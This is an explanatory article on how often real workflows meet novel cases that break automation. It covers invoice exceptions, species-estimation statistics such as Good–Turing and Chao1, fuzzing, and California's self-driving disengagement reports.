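# How Often Real Workflows Hit Novel Cases That Break Automation

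## Novel cases, exceptions and breakdowns

To automate work, engineers usually write rules for the situations they expect or train a model on records of past ones. The resulting system works well on similar cases but tends to have trouble with others, such as a street party in a self-driving car's path or a payment in a currency the system's designers left out. Then either a person steps in or the work goes wrong. How often this happens affects how much of a job a machine can take over and how many people must stay on hand. The published figures are hard to compare because they measure different things.

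Invoice approval illustrates the differences between novel cases, exceptions and breakdowns. A supplier sends an invoice, and software looks up the purchase order, checks that the goods arrived, compares the amounts and releases the payment if everything matches. Each invoice is a *case*, one unit of work passing through a process, like a taxi trip or a support ticket.

Premier's *Handling Invoice Exceptions* (2022), a help page for purchasing software, describes an invoice for ten items at $880 that differs from the goods receipt by $80. The difference exceeds the system's tolerance, so the software flags the invoice and holds it until someone clears it. The designers anticipated this kind of exception. The business software company ServiceNow likewise publishes a list of invoice exceptions for its product, with steps for resolving each.

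The Australian Taxation Office's *Exception management* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of a case the designers did not anticipate. Several suppliers of "Agency B" use accounting software with no separate field for a purchase order number, so they enter it in the Buyer Reference field, which the agency's system does not check. A staff member notices the pattern, corrects the invoices by hand and returns them to the automated workflow. The agency then changes its system to search every field.

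Suppose a third invoice arrives while the payments database is down. The amount is correct, and the agency has paid this supplier every month for years. Processing stops for this invoice too, though nothing about it is unusual.

An *exception* is a case that leaves the normal path of a process, whether or not anyone foresaw it. All three invoices are exceptions, but only the one with the misplaced order number is a *novel case*, meaning a kind of case that was absent from the experience, data or rules the engineers used to build the system. An exception is also a *breakdown* if the automation cannot finish it correctly without a person, whatever the reason. If the database is back when the software retries an hour later, the third invoice is an exception but not a breakdown. An *escalation* is when the automation hands a case to a person, as Agency B's software did. If that software had instead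 read another number on the invoice as the order number and charged the wrong order, that would have been a *silent failure*, a breakdown that the system neither flags nor hands over.

### The breakdown rate and the novelty rate

In this invented example, an office runs 1,000 invoices through its software, and an auditor later checks every one. Each novel invoice is the first of its kind.

| | Handled correctly | Broken down | Total |
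|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 890 | 90 | 980 |
| Novel | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

The breakdown rate is 10.5%, while the *novelty rate*, the probability that the next case is of a kind not seen before, is about 2%. Using the breakdown rate to estimate novelty would overstate it about fivefold. An office with no novel invoices would still have 90 breakdowns.

The novelty rate can also be higher than the breakdown rate. Suppose a second office has more varied suppliers and more robust software. Of its 1,000 invoices, 80 are novel, and the software handles 60 of those. It fails on the other 20 and on only 5 familiar invoices, so the novelty rate is 8% and the breakdown rate is 2.5%. Software can get a novel case right because the new feature often makes no difference to the task. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives the example of an AI system whose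 world model sets the maximum range of missiles at 50 km and which then encounters one that flies 51 km. This is technically new but probably harmless, a "nuisance novelty".

Silent failures also make breakdowns look rarer than they are. If 10 of the first office's 15 novel breakdowns went unflagged, its records would show 95 breakdowns. Its *straight-through rate*, the share of cases completed without human involvement, would be 90.5%, although the software got only 89.5% right.

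Real processes can be more lopsided than the invented ones. Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, studied how a large American electronics manufacturer processed about 100,000 orders a year. They use "exception" for any case that a computer cannot process correctly without manual intervention, which is a breakdown in the sense above. Every order had at least one, because the scheduling program gave each order a ship date at the end of a month and an employee then had to choose the week. Scheduling alone therefore put the breakdown rate at 100%, and none of those breakdowns came from novelty. About 8% of orders left the process with a fault that neither the computers nor the hundred order processors had caught, and that the factory or the customer found later. This is roughly the rate of silent failures, although the staff may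 have caused some of the faults themselves.

The study does not report how often novel cases occur. Strong and Miller excluded truly random events and catalogued only exceptions that occurred in more than 15% of orders or took more than five minutes to handle. The study also covers only one company, three decades ago. Still, it is good evidence that a process can constantly need people for reasons everyone involved already knows.

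### Perrow's framework

The sociologist Charles Perrow's 1967 article "A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations" compares organisations by the work they do. It uses two separate variables, the number of exceptional cases that come up and how analysable the search for a solution is when one does. In an analysable search, the worker can follow a known method, such as a manual or a calculation. Otherwise, the worker has to rely on experience and judgement. Talking About Organizations' *Comparative Analysis of Organizations*, a podcast episode on the article, notes that both variables became central to later research, including survey scales based on them.

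Together, the two questions define Perrow's four kinds of work. Routine work has few exceptional cases and engineering work has many, but in both, people can work out how to handle them by analysis. Craft work has few exceptional cases and nonroutine work has many, and no method settles them in either.

For automation, how hard a case is to resolve matters at least as much as whether it is new. The ATO's misplaced order number was new, but finding it was easy. Someone had to open the readable version of the invoice, find the number and note which field held it. A person could write those steps down, so the agency could add them to the software, and the case became familiar. By contrast, a supplier may send an invoice for extra work that it says a site manager agreed to over the phone. Offices have long known this kind of dispute, but no lookup settles it. An office still needs a person to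 handle a hundred such disputes, even if it can handle a thousand invoices like the ATO's with some software maintenance.

Perrow's framework is too coarse to give a rate of exceptions. It classifies whole lines of work, but a forecast requires classifying individual cases. A case that seems exceptional to a new clerk may also be routine for an experienced one.

### Expected and unexpected exceptions

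In the 1990s computer scientists who built workflow management systems, programs that route work between people and software according to a model of the process, drew a line by what the designers had foreseen. It goes back to Eder and Liebhart (1995), in *The Workflow Activity Model WAMO*. As Mourão and Antunes recount in *Workflow Recovery Framework for Exception Handling*, the scheme has four classes:

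- Basic failures are faults in the supporting systems, such as a database or a network.
- Application failures are faults in a program that the workflow calls on for a task, for instance when it receives unexpected data.
- Expected exceptions are events that designers can predict but that lie outside normal behaviour. A customer of a car rental company reports an accident, and the company has to reschedule every later booking for that car.
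- Unexpected exceptions arise where the model does not match the business, for example after a change in the rules.

The $80 discrepancy is an expected exception, and the database outage is a basic failure. The misplaced order number is harder to classify. It looks like an unexpected exception, but a programmer who saw the matching software fail on it might well log it as an application failure. Two offices with identical invoices could therefore report different numbers of unexpected exceptions.

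The split matters because designers can specify a handler, a prepared response such as reassigning the work or undoing it, only for exceptions of an expected type. *Workflow Exception Patterns*, by Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede, reviews the research and commercial products of its day and sorts the events that software can detect, for which handlers can be specified, into five groups: failed work items, missed deadlines, unavailable resources, external triggers and violated constraints.

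The word "unexpected" is slightly misleading. In *A Collaborative Framework for Unexpected Exception Handling*, Mourão and Antunes point out that designers also leave out exceptions they can predict, to keep the model simple, and they argue for a continuum from expected to unexpected. Exceptions that designers predicted but left out stop the software just as unimagined ones do, but they are very different for forecasting because somebody could have estimated their frequency beforehand.

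The normal path is also not always as definite as the models imply. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1983), who observed an accounts payable office, argued that carrying out a procedure includes working out what it means in the case at hand. If she is right, clerks make small adjustments all day that no one would think to record as exceptions, and a count of exceptions depends partly on what the person counting considers an exception.

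### The denominator

The same failures can produce rates that differ by orders of magnitude, depending on the denominator. Each order in Strong and Miller's study held about 250 pieces of information, and about 8,000 orders were faulty. If each faulty order contained exactly one wrong piece, the failure rate would be 8% per order but 0.032% per piece of information (8,000 in 25 million).

Breakdown rates also differ between steps and cases. If each step has probability *p* of breaking down, and the steps are independent, then a case of *n* steps has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* of at least one breakdown. With *p* at 1% and 20 steps, that probability is about 18%. But steps are seldom independent. For example, one misread supplier name will make several checks fail on the same invoice. When breakdowns cluster this way, fewer cases break down than the formula predicts.

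The rate at which automated vehicles need help is usually measured per mile or per hour. A car that needs help once every 1,000 miles needs it every 50 hours in city traffic at 20 miles an hour, and roughly every 17 hours on a motorway at 60. Rates per mile are suited to comparisons with human drivers and are the natural way to measure *disengagements*, the switches from automated to human driving during tests that California required companies to report. Companies can use hourly rates to plan staffing for *remote assistance*, in which a distant person advises a driverless vehicle that keeps control of the driving.

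Mourão and Antunes cite a finding that exceptions took up almost half of the total working time in an office. Their share of cases could be much smaller. For example, if 950 routine invoices take a minute each and 50 exceptions take 19 minutes each, the exceptions are 5% of the cases but take half of the working time.

The straight-through rate also depends on which cases are counted. Suppose 300 of 1,000 invoices arrive on paper and go directly to staff, and the software completes 630 of the other 700. Its straight-through rate is 90% counting only the invoices it received, but 63% counting all the invoices the office had to pay.

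An *event log*, a timestamped record of which step happened for which case, lets an analyst choose the unit to count afterwards. It also makes it possible to count *variants*, the distinct sequences of steps that cases follow through a process. Suppose 1,000 invoices follow 40 variants, and 30 of these occur only once. Three quarters of the variants are then one-offs, but they account for 3% of the invoices. Those 30 belong to the *long tail*, the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of the work.

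### Novelty is relative to a system

Whether a case is novel depends on the system handling it. *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (2022) notes that what is new to one system may be old to another with different knowledge of the world. *NovPhy* (2023) reports that a research programme of the American defence agency DARPA also defines novelties relative to the system, as situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions in a system's model of the world outside it.

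At the manufacturer Strong and Miller studied, for example, a program used a table to assign each component of an order to a factory. The table did not include a company constraint that components sharing a cabinet must come from the same plant. Order processors therefore checked every line of every order, and between a quarter and a half of orders had a wrong assignment. These orders fell outside the program's rules, but the staff checked them quickly because they knew what mistakes to look for. A kind of case can therefore be novel to a system and also very common. It adds to the novelty rate only when it first appears, but it keeps causing breakdowns until someone changes the program.

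Replacing the system changes which cases are novel. A script that reads the order number from one fixed field has no rule for a number in Buyer Reference. A language model has very likely been trained on business documents with reference numbers in many different places, and an *agent*, an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools, could search the invoice for the number and check it against the list of open orders. Other cases that the script handles would be new to the model. Suppose the office charges everything from one depot to another department's budget, under an agreement recorded only in the old script. The model would have no record of that agreement when it processed those invoices. An office that replaces the script with an agent therefore can't assume that its old exception records show which cases will be new to the agent.

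Encountering a novel case is different from recognizing it as novel. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) says a system identifies a situation as novel if its internal state *s* at that moment is in *N*, the set of states that count as judging the world to be novel. *N* can be empty. Many simple scripts fit this case because they have no state that means "this is new". When such a script receives a novel invoice, it either crashes or processes it as an ordinary one, which is how silent failures arise.

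A system that labels items as novel needs a threshold. *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* describes the usual method of scoring how far a new item lies from the training data and calling it novel if the score reaches a chosen value. People who count new kinds of case by hand also choose how different a case must be to count as new, but less explicitly. An analyst who sorts invoices by supplier, layout and type of mismatch will find a higher novelty rate than one who sorts the same invoices by type of mismatch alone.

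## The statistics of cases not yet seen

An office can use its records of past invoices to estimate how often new kinds of invoice will arrive. These estimates rely mainly on the kinds that have appeared only once or twice. Statisticians developed the methods for other purposes, including codebreaking and counting butterfly species. Most of these methods start by counting how many kinds have occurred once, twice, three times and so on.

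Suppose an office has sorted 1,000 past invoices into 40 kinds. Twelve kinds occurred once, six occurred twice and four occurred three times. The other 18 kinds account for the remaining 964 invoices.

### The chance that the next case is new

In a random ordering of the 1,000 invoices, the last one is of a new kind if none of the other 999 is of the same kind. Exactly 12 invoices are the only ones of their kind, so the chance that the last invoice is new is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. If future invoices come from the same source as past ones, the next invoice has about the same chance of being new.

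In general the estimate is *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases and *f*₁ is the number of *singletons*, kinds of case that occurred exactly once. Statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing, whom Good credited with the idea.

If a kind has probability *p*, the chance that it is missing from *n* cases and then turns up in the next one is *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that it occurs exactly once in *n* cases is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). Dividing this by *n* gives *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is larger than the first chance only by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*), a negligible difference for rare kinds. Summed over all kinds, *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* gives the novelty rate and *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) gives the expected value of *f*₁/*n*. This works however many kinds there are and however common each one is.

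Because of that small factor, the estimate is slightly too high on average. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore recommends it to software companies as a cautious bound. The paper treats each beta-test report as a case and each distinct defect as a kind. The share of reports whose defect appears in no other report is then, on average, an upper bound on the share of users who will meet a defect that testing missed. In simulations of 25 reports from a program with 20 equally common bugs, the estimate averaged 29.3% against a true rate of 27.7%. But it reached or exceeded the true rate in only 53% of runs, so a manager with one set of reports can't treat it as a ceiling.

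The estimate is better reported with a margin of error. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives a formula for the estimator's mean squared error that depends only on the expected numbers of kinds seen once and twice. With the office's counts, this gives a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, so the novelty rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.2%.

### How many kinds are missing

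The Good–Turing estimate gives the combined frequency of the missing kinds but not their number. To estimate that number, ecologists often use Chao1, which the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984. It adds *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number of kinds observed, where *f*₂ is the number of kinds that occurred twice. (The full formula multiplies the added term by (*n* − 1)/*n*, which hardly matters here.) For the office, the estimated total is 40 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 52, so about 12 kinds are missing.

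This is a lower bound. Suppose a kind occurs λ times on average in a sample of this size. If it is fairly rare, its chances of occurring zero, one and two times are about e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ/2. Adding these up over all kinds gives the expected values of *f*₀, *f*₁ and *f*₂, the numbers of kinds that occur zero, one and two times. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that, for these expected values, *f*₀ is at least *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). The two are equal only if all kinds are equally common.

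The true number can be far higher. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues, 2013) analysed a soil sample containing 26,079 bacteria from 2,880 species, and constructed three communities consistent with it, with 10,000, 100,000 and one million species. The rarest species made up 0.5% of each community, so the sample held almost no information about how many of them there were. Estimates can even rank communities in the wrong order. In another constructed example, Chao1 estimated that one community had almost ten times as many species as another, when it had a twentieth as many.

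The number of missing kinds may not matter to an office that only wants to know how much work they will cause this month. Twelve missing kinds that each turn up once in 1,000 invoices would produce a novelty rate of 1.2%, and so would 12,000 missing kinds that each turn up once in a million. But the office would see most of the 12 kinds within a couple of thousand invoices, after which novelty would become rare. With 12,000 kinds, the novelty rate would barely fall for years.

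### Forecasting new kinds

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet came back from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in two more. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) recounts that Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times and so on. The answer, in the form Good and Toulmin later gave it, is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on, which comes to 75.

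When the new sample is *t* times the size of the old one, the Good–Toulmin forecast of the number of new kinds is *tf*₁ − *t*²*f*₂ + *t*³*f*₃ and so on. A kind that occurs λ times on average in the old sample is absent from it with probability e^−λ and appears in the new one with probability 1 − e^−*t*λ. Expanding the second probability as a power series and multiplying by the first gives *t* times the chance that the kind occurs once in the old sample, minus *t*² times the chance that it occurs twice, plus *t*³ times the chance that it occurs three times, and so on. Adding these chances over all kinds gives expected counts, and replacing those with the observed counts gives the formula. If the new sample is a single case, *t* is 1/*n* and the forecast is almost exactly the Good–Turing estimate.

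For the office's next 500 invoices, *t* is 0.5. The first three terms add up to 6 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 5, so about five new kinds should arrive. The later terms depend on how many kinds occurred four or more times, and they are small because those counts are multiplied by 1/16, 1/32 and so on.

*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) derives a prediction interval for this forecast. For the office, the interval runs from zero to about 11 new kinds. It is strictly valid only for large counts, so this range is a rough guide, but it shows that the office would have no good reason to conclude that something had changed if it met nine new kinds.

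The formula breaks down when the new sample is larger than the old one. For the next 3,000 invoices, *t* is 3, and the running total after one, two and three terms is 36, −18 and 90. Orlitsky and colleagues reduce the weight of the later terms, which makes useful forecasts possible for samples up to about log *n* times the size of the original. They also prove that no method can do much better than this for every possible population. But in Eriksson's simulations, which forecast 5,000 draws from the previous 1,000, intervals around this smoothed forecast that should have contained the true number 95% of the time did so between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the population. Intervals around his own new estimator did so between 78% and 96% of the time.

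Forecasts further ahead depend on an assumption about the missing kinds. Haegeman and colleagues give formulas for two extremes, one in which the missing kinds are about as common as the rarest observed ones and one in which each missing kind will only ever occur once. Eriksson also gives a formula for the case where frequencies follow a *power law*, which means that they fall in proportion to some power of a kind's rank. Applying all three formulas to the office gives these forecasts:

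| Assumption about the missing kinds | New kinds in the next 500 invoices | New kinds in the next 9,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| About as common as the rarest observed kinds | 4.7 | 12 |
| Frequencies follow a power law | 5.2 | 40 |
| Each occurs only once, ever | 6.0 | 108 |

The forecasts nearly agree for 500 invoices but differ ninefold for 9,000, and the office can't tell from its 1,000 invoices which forecast is right.

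### Why a heavy tail resists more data

A long tail is heavy if the rare kinds together still account for a substantial share of cases. Suppose the second most common kind of invoice is a quarter as frequent as the most common, the third is a ninth as frequent, and the *k*-th is 1/*k*² as frequent. After *n* invoices, the office will have seen most kinds whose frequency is well above 1/*n*, which are those up to a rank of roughly √*n*. Kinds beyond rank *K* have a combined frequency roughly proportional to 1/*K*, so the novelty rate is proportional to 1/√*n*, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many invoices. In this model, the novelty rate is about 2.2% after 1,000 invoices, 0.22% after 100,000 and 0.022% after ten million.

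The tail in the example office seems to be lighter than it would be with frequencies of 1/*k*². Under a power law, the share of observed kinds that have been seen only once settles at a constant, which Eriksson uses to estimate how heavy the tail is. That share is a half for 1/*k*², but in the office it is 12 out of 40, or 0.3. If that figure is right, cutting novelty tenfold would take about 27 times as many invoices.

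The Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman uses heavy tails to argue that companies can't make self-driving cars safe just by driving them and fixing each failure. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), slides for a NASA workshop, he imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and a company that tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each arising once every 100 million miles, the company will see each about ten times and can with luck fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each arising once every 100 billion miles, the company will see only 1% of them. After it fixes those, the car will still meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that cars must also handle novelty and detect when they have met a surprise.

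A company could tell which of these situations it is in by counting singletons. In either case, it would log about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. With 100 kinds, almost none would be singletons. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would be, and the Good–Turing estimate would be a 99% chance that the next surprise would be of a new kind. Koopman's 100,000 equally rare kinds are an extreme case. If the frequency of the *k*th most common kind were proportional to 1/*k*², testing would reduce novelty, but very slowly.

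The main reply to Koopman is that a system that generalises doesn't need to learn each case separately. Suppose his 100,000 kinds of surprise fall into 100 families of 1,000, and a fix for one member of a family works for the rest. Each family then comes up once every 100 million miles, and the company can deal with all of them in a billion miles of testing. The argument therefore depends on how many other cases each fix works for, which can't be worked out from the number of rare cases.

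People often generalise well enough to avoid a mistake they have never made. In his more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes seeing a person by the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. He slowed down because something looked odd, and then noticed that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a leash he couldn't see.

However, Koopman doubts that current self-driving systems generalise this well. Many of his examples are new combinations of ordinary things. For instance, if a person is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a driver should wait for them to cross and then go, but if the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the driver should stay stopped. He adds that retraining may not fix even a known problem, and cites a 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis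 to stop for school buses. He speculates that training a single network to do all of the driving makes unwanted behaviour hard to remove.

A commenter in the online discussion *What's Hard About Long Tails?* takes a position between these, agreeing that general solutions are better but arguing that fixing problems one at a time could still produce a superhuman driver, because failures can be unlikely even when there are many possible ones. This is largely right. A heavy tail makes progress slow, but a company can stop once the remaining risk is low enough, which may happen long before it has seen every possible failure.

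### When nothing has happened yet

Sometimes the event of interest has not happened in any of the *n* cases observed. If its probability in each case is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about e^−3, or 5%, when *p* is 3/*n*. A higher rate would make *n* cases without the event even less likely, so 3/*n* is an upper bound on the rate at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An auditor who checks 1,000 invoices and finds no silent failures can rule out a rate above 0.3% at that confidence level, but a rate of 0.3% would still mean 300 failures in 100,000 invoices.

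The office could also use the rule to check for novelty directly. It could freeze its list of 40 kinds and compare 1,000 new invoices against it. If every invoice matches a kind on the list, the office can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of invoices fall outside the list. This bound is more informative than the Good–Turing estimate, which is zero when a sample has no singletons.

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is the best case,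 because it assumes no deaths. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive.

The arithmetic was not new. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, complained that the paper mentions neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had preceded it in aerospace by almost a quarter of a century. In the same exchange, Koopman called the paper dated and said researchers had since explored the limits of such calculations. One limit is that the formula treats all miles as interchangeable, so a company that changes its software or moves to a harder city can't simply add the new miles to the old ones.

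Low rates per step also compound over long tasks. If each of 50 independent steps has a 1% chance of being novel, about 39% of tasks (1 − 0.99^50) will contain at least one novel step. Keeping that share below 5% would require a chance per step of about 0.1%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is this low would take almost 3,000 steps with no novel ones.

Real steps are seldom independent, though. A commenter in the long-tails discussion points out that when a car that is safe on 99% of trips fails, the cause looks like one mistake, such as classifying a woman holding a bicycle as riding it, rather than six subsystems failing separately.

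### Software testing as species discovery

Software testers have used these estimators too. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to another program to try to crash it. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal caught by an ecologist, and each path through the code as a species. The tester can then estimate the chance that the next input will take a path not yet seen.

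Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on a library that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, of which 447 were singletons. The Good–Turing estimate was 7 in a million, or about one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 singletons remained, and the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million, or one new path every 15 minutes. The fuzzer had found its latest path 31 seconds earlier, so a tester going by the time since the last discovery would have thought there was much more to find. That time varied by a factor of up to 10,000, while the estimate was much steadier.

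Chao1's early estimates were less accurate. Böhme's figures imply estimates of about 6,370 total paths at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was therefore probably almost a thousand too high, even though Chao1 is supposed to be a lower bound. The 24-hour estimate was certainly too low.

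A likely reason is that AFL does not draw its inputs independently. When an input reaches a new path, AFL makes more inputs like it, so one discovery can lead to many others. Böhme also forecast how much of the code the fuzzer would reach, and eight of eleven forecasts were within one percentage point. But ten minutes into the run, when the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the code, the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, and the fuzzer reached 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to this adaptive sampling. An office that wins a customer in a new country could see something similar, because one unfamiliar invoice may be the first of many unfamiliar kinds.

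The estimates also apply only to inputs that the fuzzer could generate, a point Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make to distinguish their method from Böhme's. A fuzzer may often hit a bug that no customer ever will, and ten bugs behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. A company has to sample users to estimate how many will meet a new bug. Similarly, an office that estimates novelty from a set of test invoices can apply the figure to live work only if both have the same mix of invoices.

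### Where the assumptions fail

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the use of species statistics for security flaws because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and because the draws are not independent. Böhme avoids the first problem by counting paths, which the testing tools label automatically. An office has no such labels, so both objections apply to it.

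When related cases arrive together, the estimate can make novelty look rarer than it is. If a supplier sends 30 invoices of an unfamiliar kind in one batch, a count by invoice gives 30 occurrences, so the kind is not a singleton even though it arrived only once. Eriksson's remedy is to treat the batch as the unit of sampling, just as a butterfly collector's days are more plausibly independent than the individual butterflies. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) describes a similar approach for software testing, which groups all inputs from a fixed time interval and records which parts of the program they collectively reached. The office could count the batches or days in which each kind appeared. This helps only if each group contains a limited number of kinds. Eriksson gives the example of animals that all live in one cave, where an expedition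 finds either every species or none, and no estimator can forecast the result.

The process must also stay the same. An estimate based on invoices received between January and November is of little use to the office for predicting kinds that appear only at the end of the financial year, and a new tax rule can suddenly create several kinds. A larger sample doesn't solve this, because the older invoices it adds may come from a process that no longer exists.

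The estimate also depends on how finely the office sorts its invoices. It can range from zero, if all invoices count as one kind, to 100%, if every invoice is its own kind. Biologists face the same choice with bacteria, and Haegeman and colleagues note that there is no unambiguous way to define a microbial species. A common working definition is 97% similarity in one gene. For automation, it makes sense to put two invoices in the same kind if the same handling works for both. The novelty rate then measures how often an invoice needs handling that no earlier invoice needed.

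Recording errors matter because they often look like singletons. If four of the office's 12 singletons were actually common invoices with mistyped codes, the novelty rate would be 0.8% instead of 1.2%, and Chao1 would give 41 kinds instead of 52. Errors can also hide singletons. If a supplier sends a rare invoice twice and the office logs both copies, that kind no longer counts as a singleton. Eriksson mentions the same problem with duplicates in a survey of tropical fish, where several divers may have reported the same fish. A list that records each known problem only once, as many bug trackers do, is the worst case. Every entry is a singleton, so the Good–Turing estimate is 100% whatever the true rate.

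### Small samples

With few cases, a single invoice can change the estimate noticeably. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) call this fragility in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*. To measure it when forecasting the number of new kinds, they use the share of observed kinds that are singletons, which is 0.3 for the office. For the novelty rate, they use the estimated combined frequency of the singletons divided by that of all observed kinds. They then move the usual estimate towards 50%, which they regard as the least committed value, and move it further when fragility is high.

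In one of their examples, a language model answered the same question about oil producers 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which occurred once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 3/15, or 20%. They set the true figure for the example at 21%, and their correction moves the estimate to 20.4%. That improvement is much smaller than the uncertainty. If two or four meanings had occurred once instead of three, the estimate would have been 13% or 27%. Skorski's formula gives a standard error of about 17 percentage points, though it is only approximate for so few answers.

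Vipulanandan and colleagues ran 360 experiments on artificial populations, Shakespeare's works and a Google word-frequency list. On a score that combines average error with its spread, their method roughly tied with Good–Turing on the artificial populations and beat it on the Shakespeare and Google data. It did much better than several other estimators, including Chao1, at forecasting the number of new kinds, but only slightly better than Good–Toulmin on the artificial populations. Chao1 is at a disadvantage here because it estimates the total number of missing kinds, not how many will turn up soon.

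A neutral value of 50% also seems hard to justify for an office whose novelty rate is around 1%. This does little harm in practice, because with the paper's settings the correction cannot raise the office's 1.2% above 1.35%. The office would learn more by pulling the 12 singleton invoices and checking whether each is the only one of its kind.

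## Test-driver takeovers in California, 2014 to 2026

From 2014 to 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements. The reports cover tens of millions of miles, but they mix all kinds of takeovers, so nobody can tell from them what share came from novel situations.

### What companies had to report

A disengagement occurred when the self-driving technology failed or the test driver had to take control to drive safely (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021, *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*). Under section 227.50 of title 13 of the California Code of Regulations, the company had to state whether the car or the driver initiated each disengagement, describe the circumstances in language a non-technical person could understand, and give the miles each vehicle drove autonomously each month.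 The reporting year ran from December to November, and reports were due on January 1. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) once suspended a company's testing permit for not filing a report, according to CollisionWeek.

According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), companies did not have to report tests on private roads, in other states or in simulation, or tests of systems below Level 3, the level at which a car drives itself but may ask a person to take over. They also did not have to report disengagements of vehicles in commercial service, which run under a separate deployment permit.

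The exemption for commercial service came to cover most of the driving by Waymo, the largest robotaxi company. Waymo had logged 127 million fully autonomous miles by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), but only about 3.3 million test miles in California in the year to November. The California Legislature's 2024 bill *CA AB3061* would have extended the reports to deployed vehicles from July 2025, but the exemption was still in place in February 2026.

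### The figures

Test vehicles drove more than 9 million miles in California between December 2024 and November 2025. That was about twice the previous year's 4,498,066 miles, of which 552,895 had no safety driver, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from an advocacy group that opposes Nuro's planned robotaxi service with Uber, gives these figures from the DMV's data for the latest year:

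| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox's cars went 94 times as far between disengagements as Nuro's. Chance can't explain the gap. If Zoox's disengagements were independent and came at a constant rate, its count of 20 would be consistent with a true rate between one per 39,000 miles and one per 99,000 miles. But the DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies, which test different vehicles on different roads.

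Even one company's rate can change a lot in a year. Nuro had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024, or one every 2,044 miles, and its rate was about three times as high in 2025. The cause could be worse software, a move to harder streets, or an instruction to drivers to be more careful, but the totals don't show which.

Waymo's figures for 2016 and 2017 come from The Robot Report, those for 2018 from Automotive Fleet, and those for 2019 from *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, a reposted news article.

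| Year | Waymo's test miles in California | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 635,868 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 352,545 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | 1.26 million | about 11,000 |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | about 13,000 |
| 2025 | 3.35 million | 19,234 |

The distance between disengagements almost quadrupled from 2016 to 2025, although the rate got worse in 2021. The table leaves out most of Waymo's driving. In 2017 the company drove nearly 2 million autonomous miles, mostly outside California because it was preparing to launch a service in Phoenix. The California reports covered less than a fifth of those miles.

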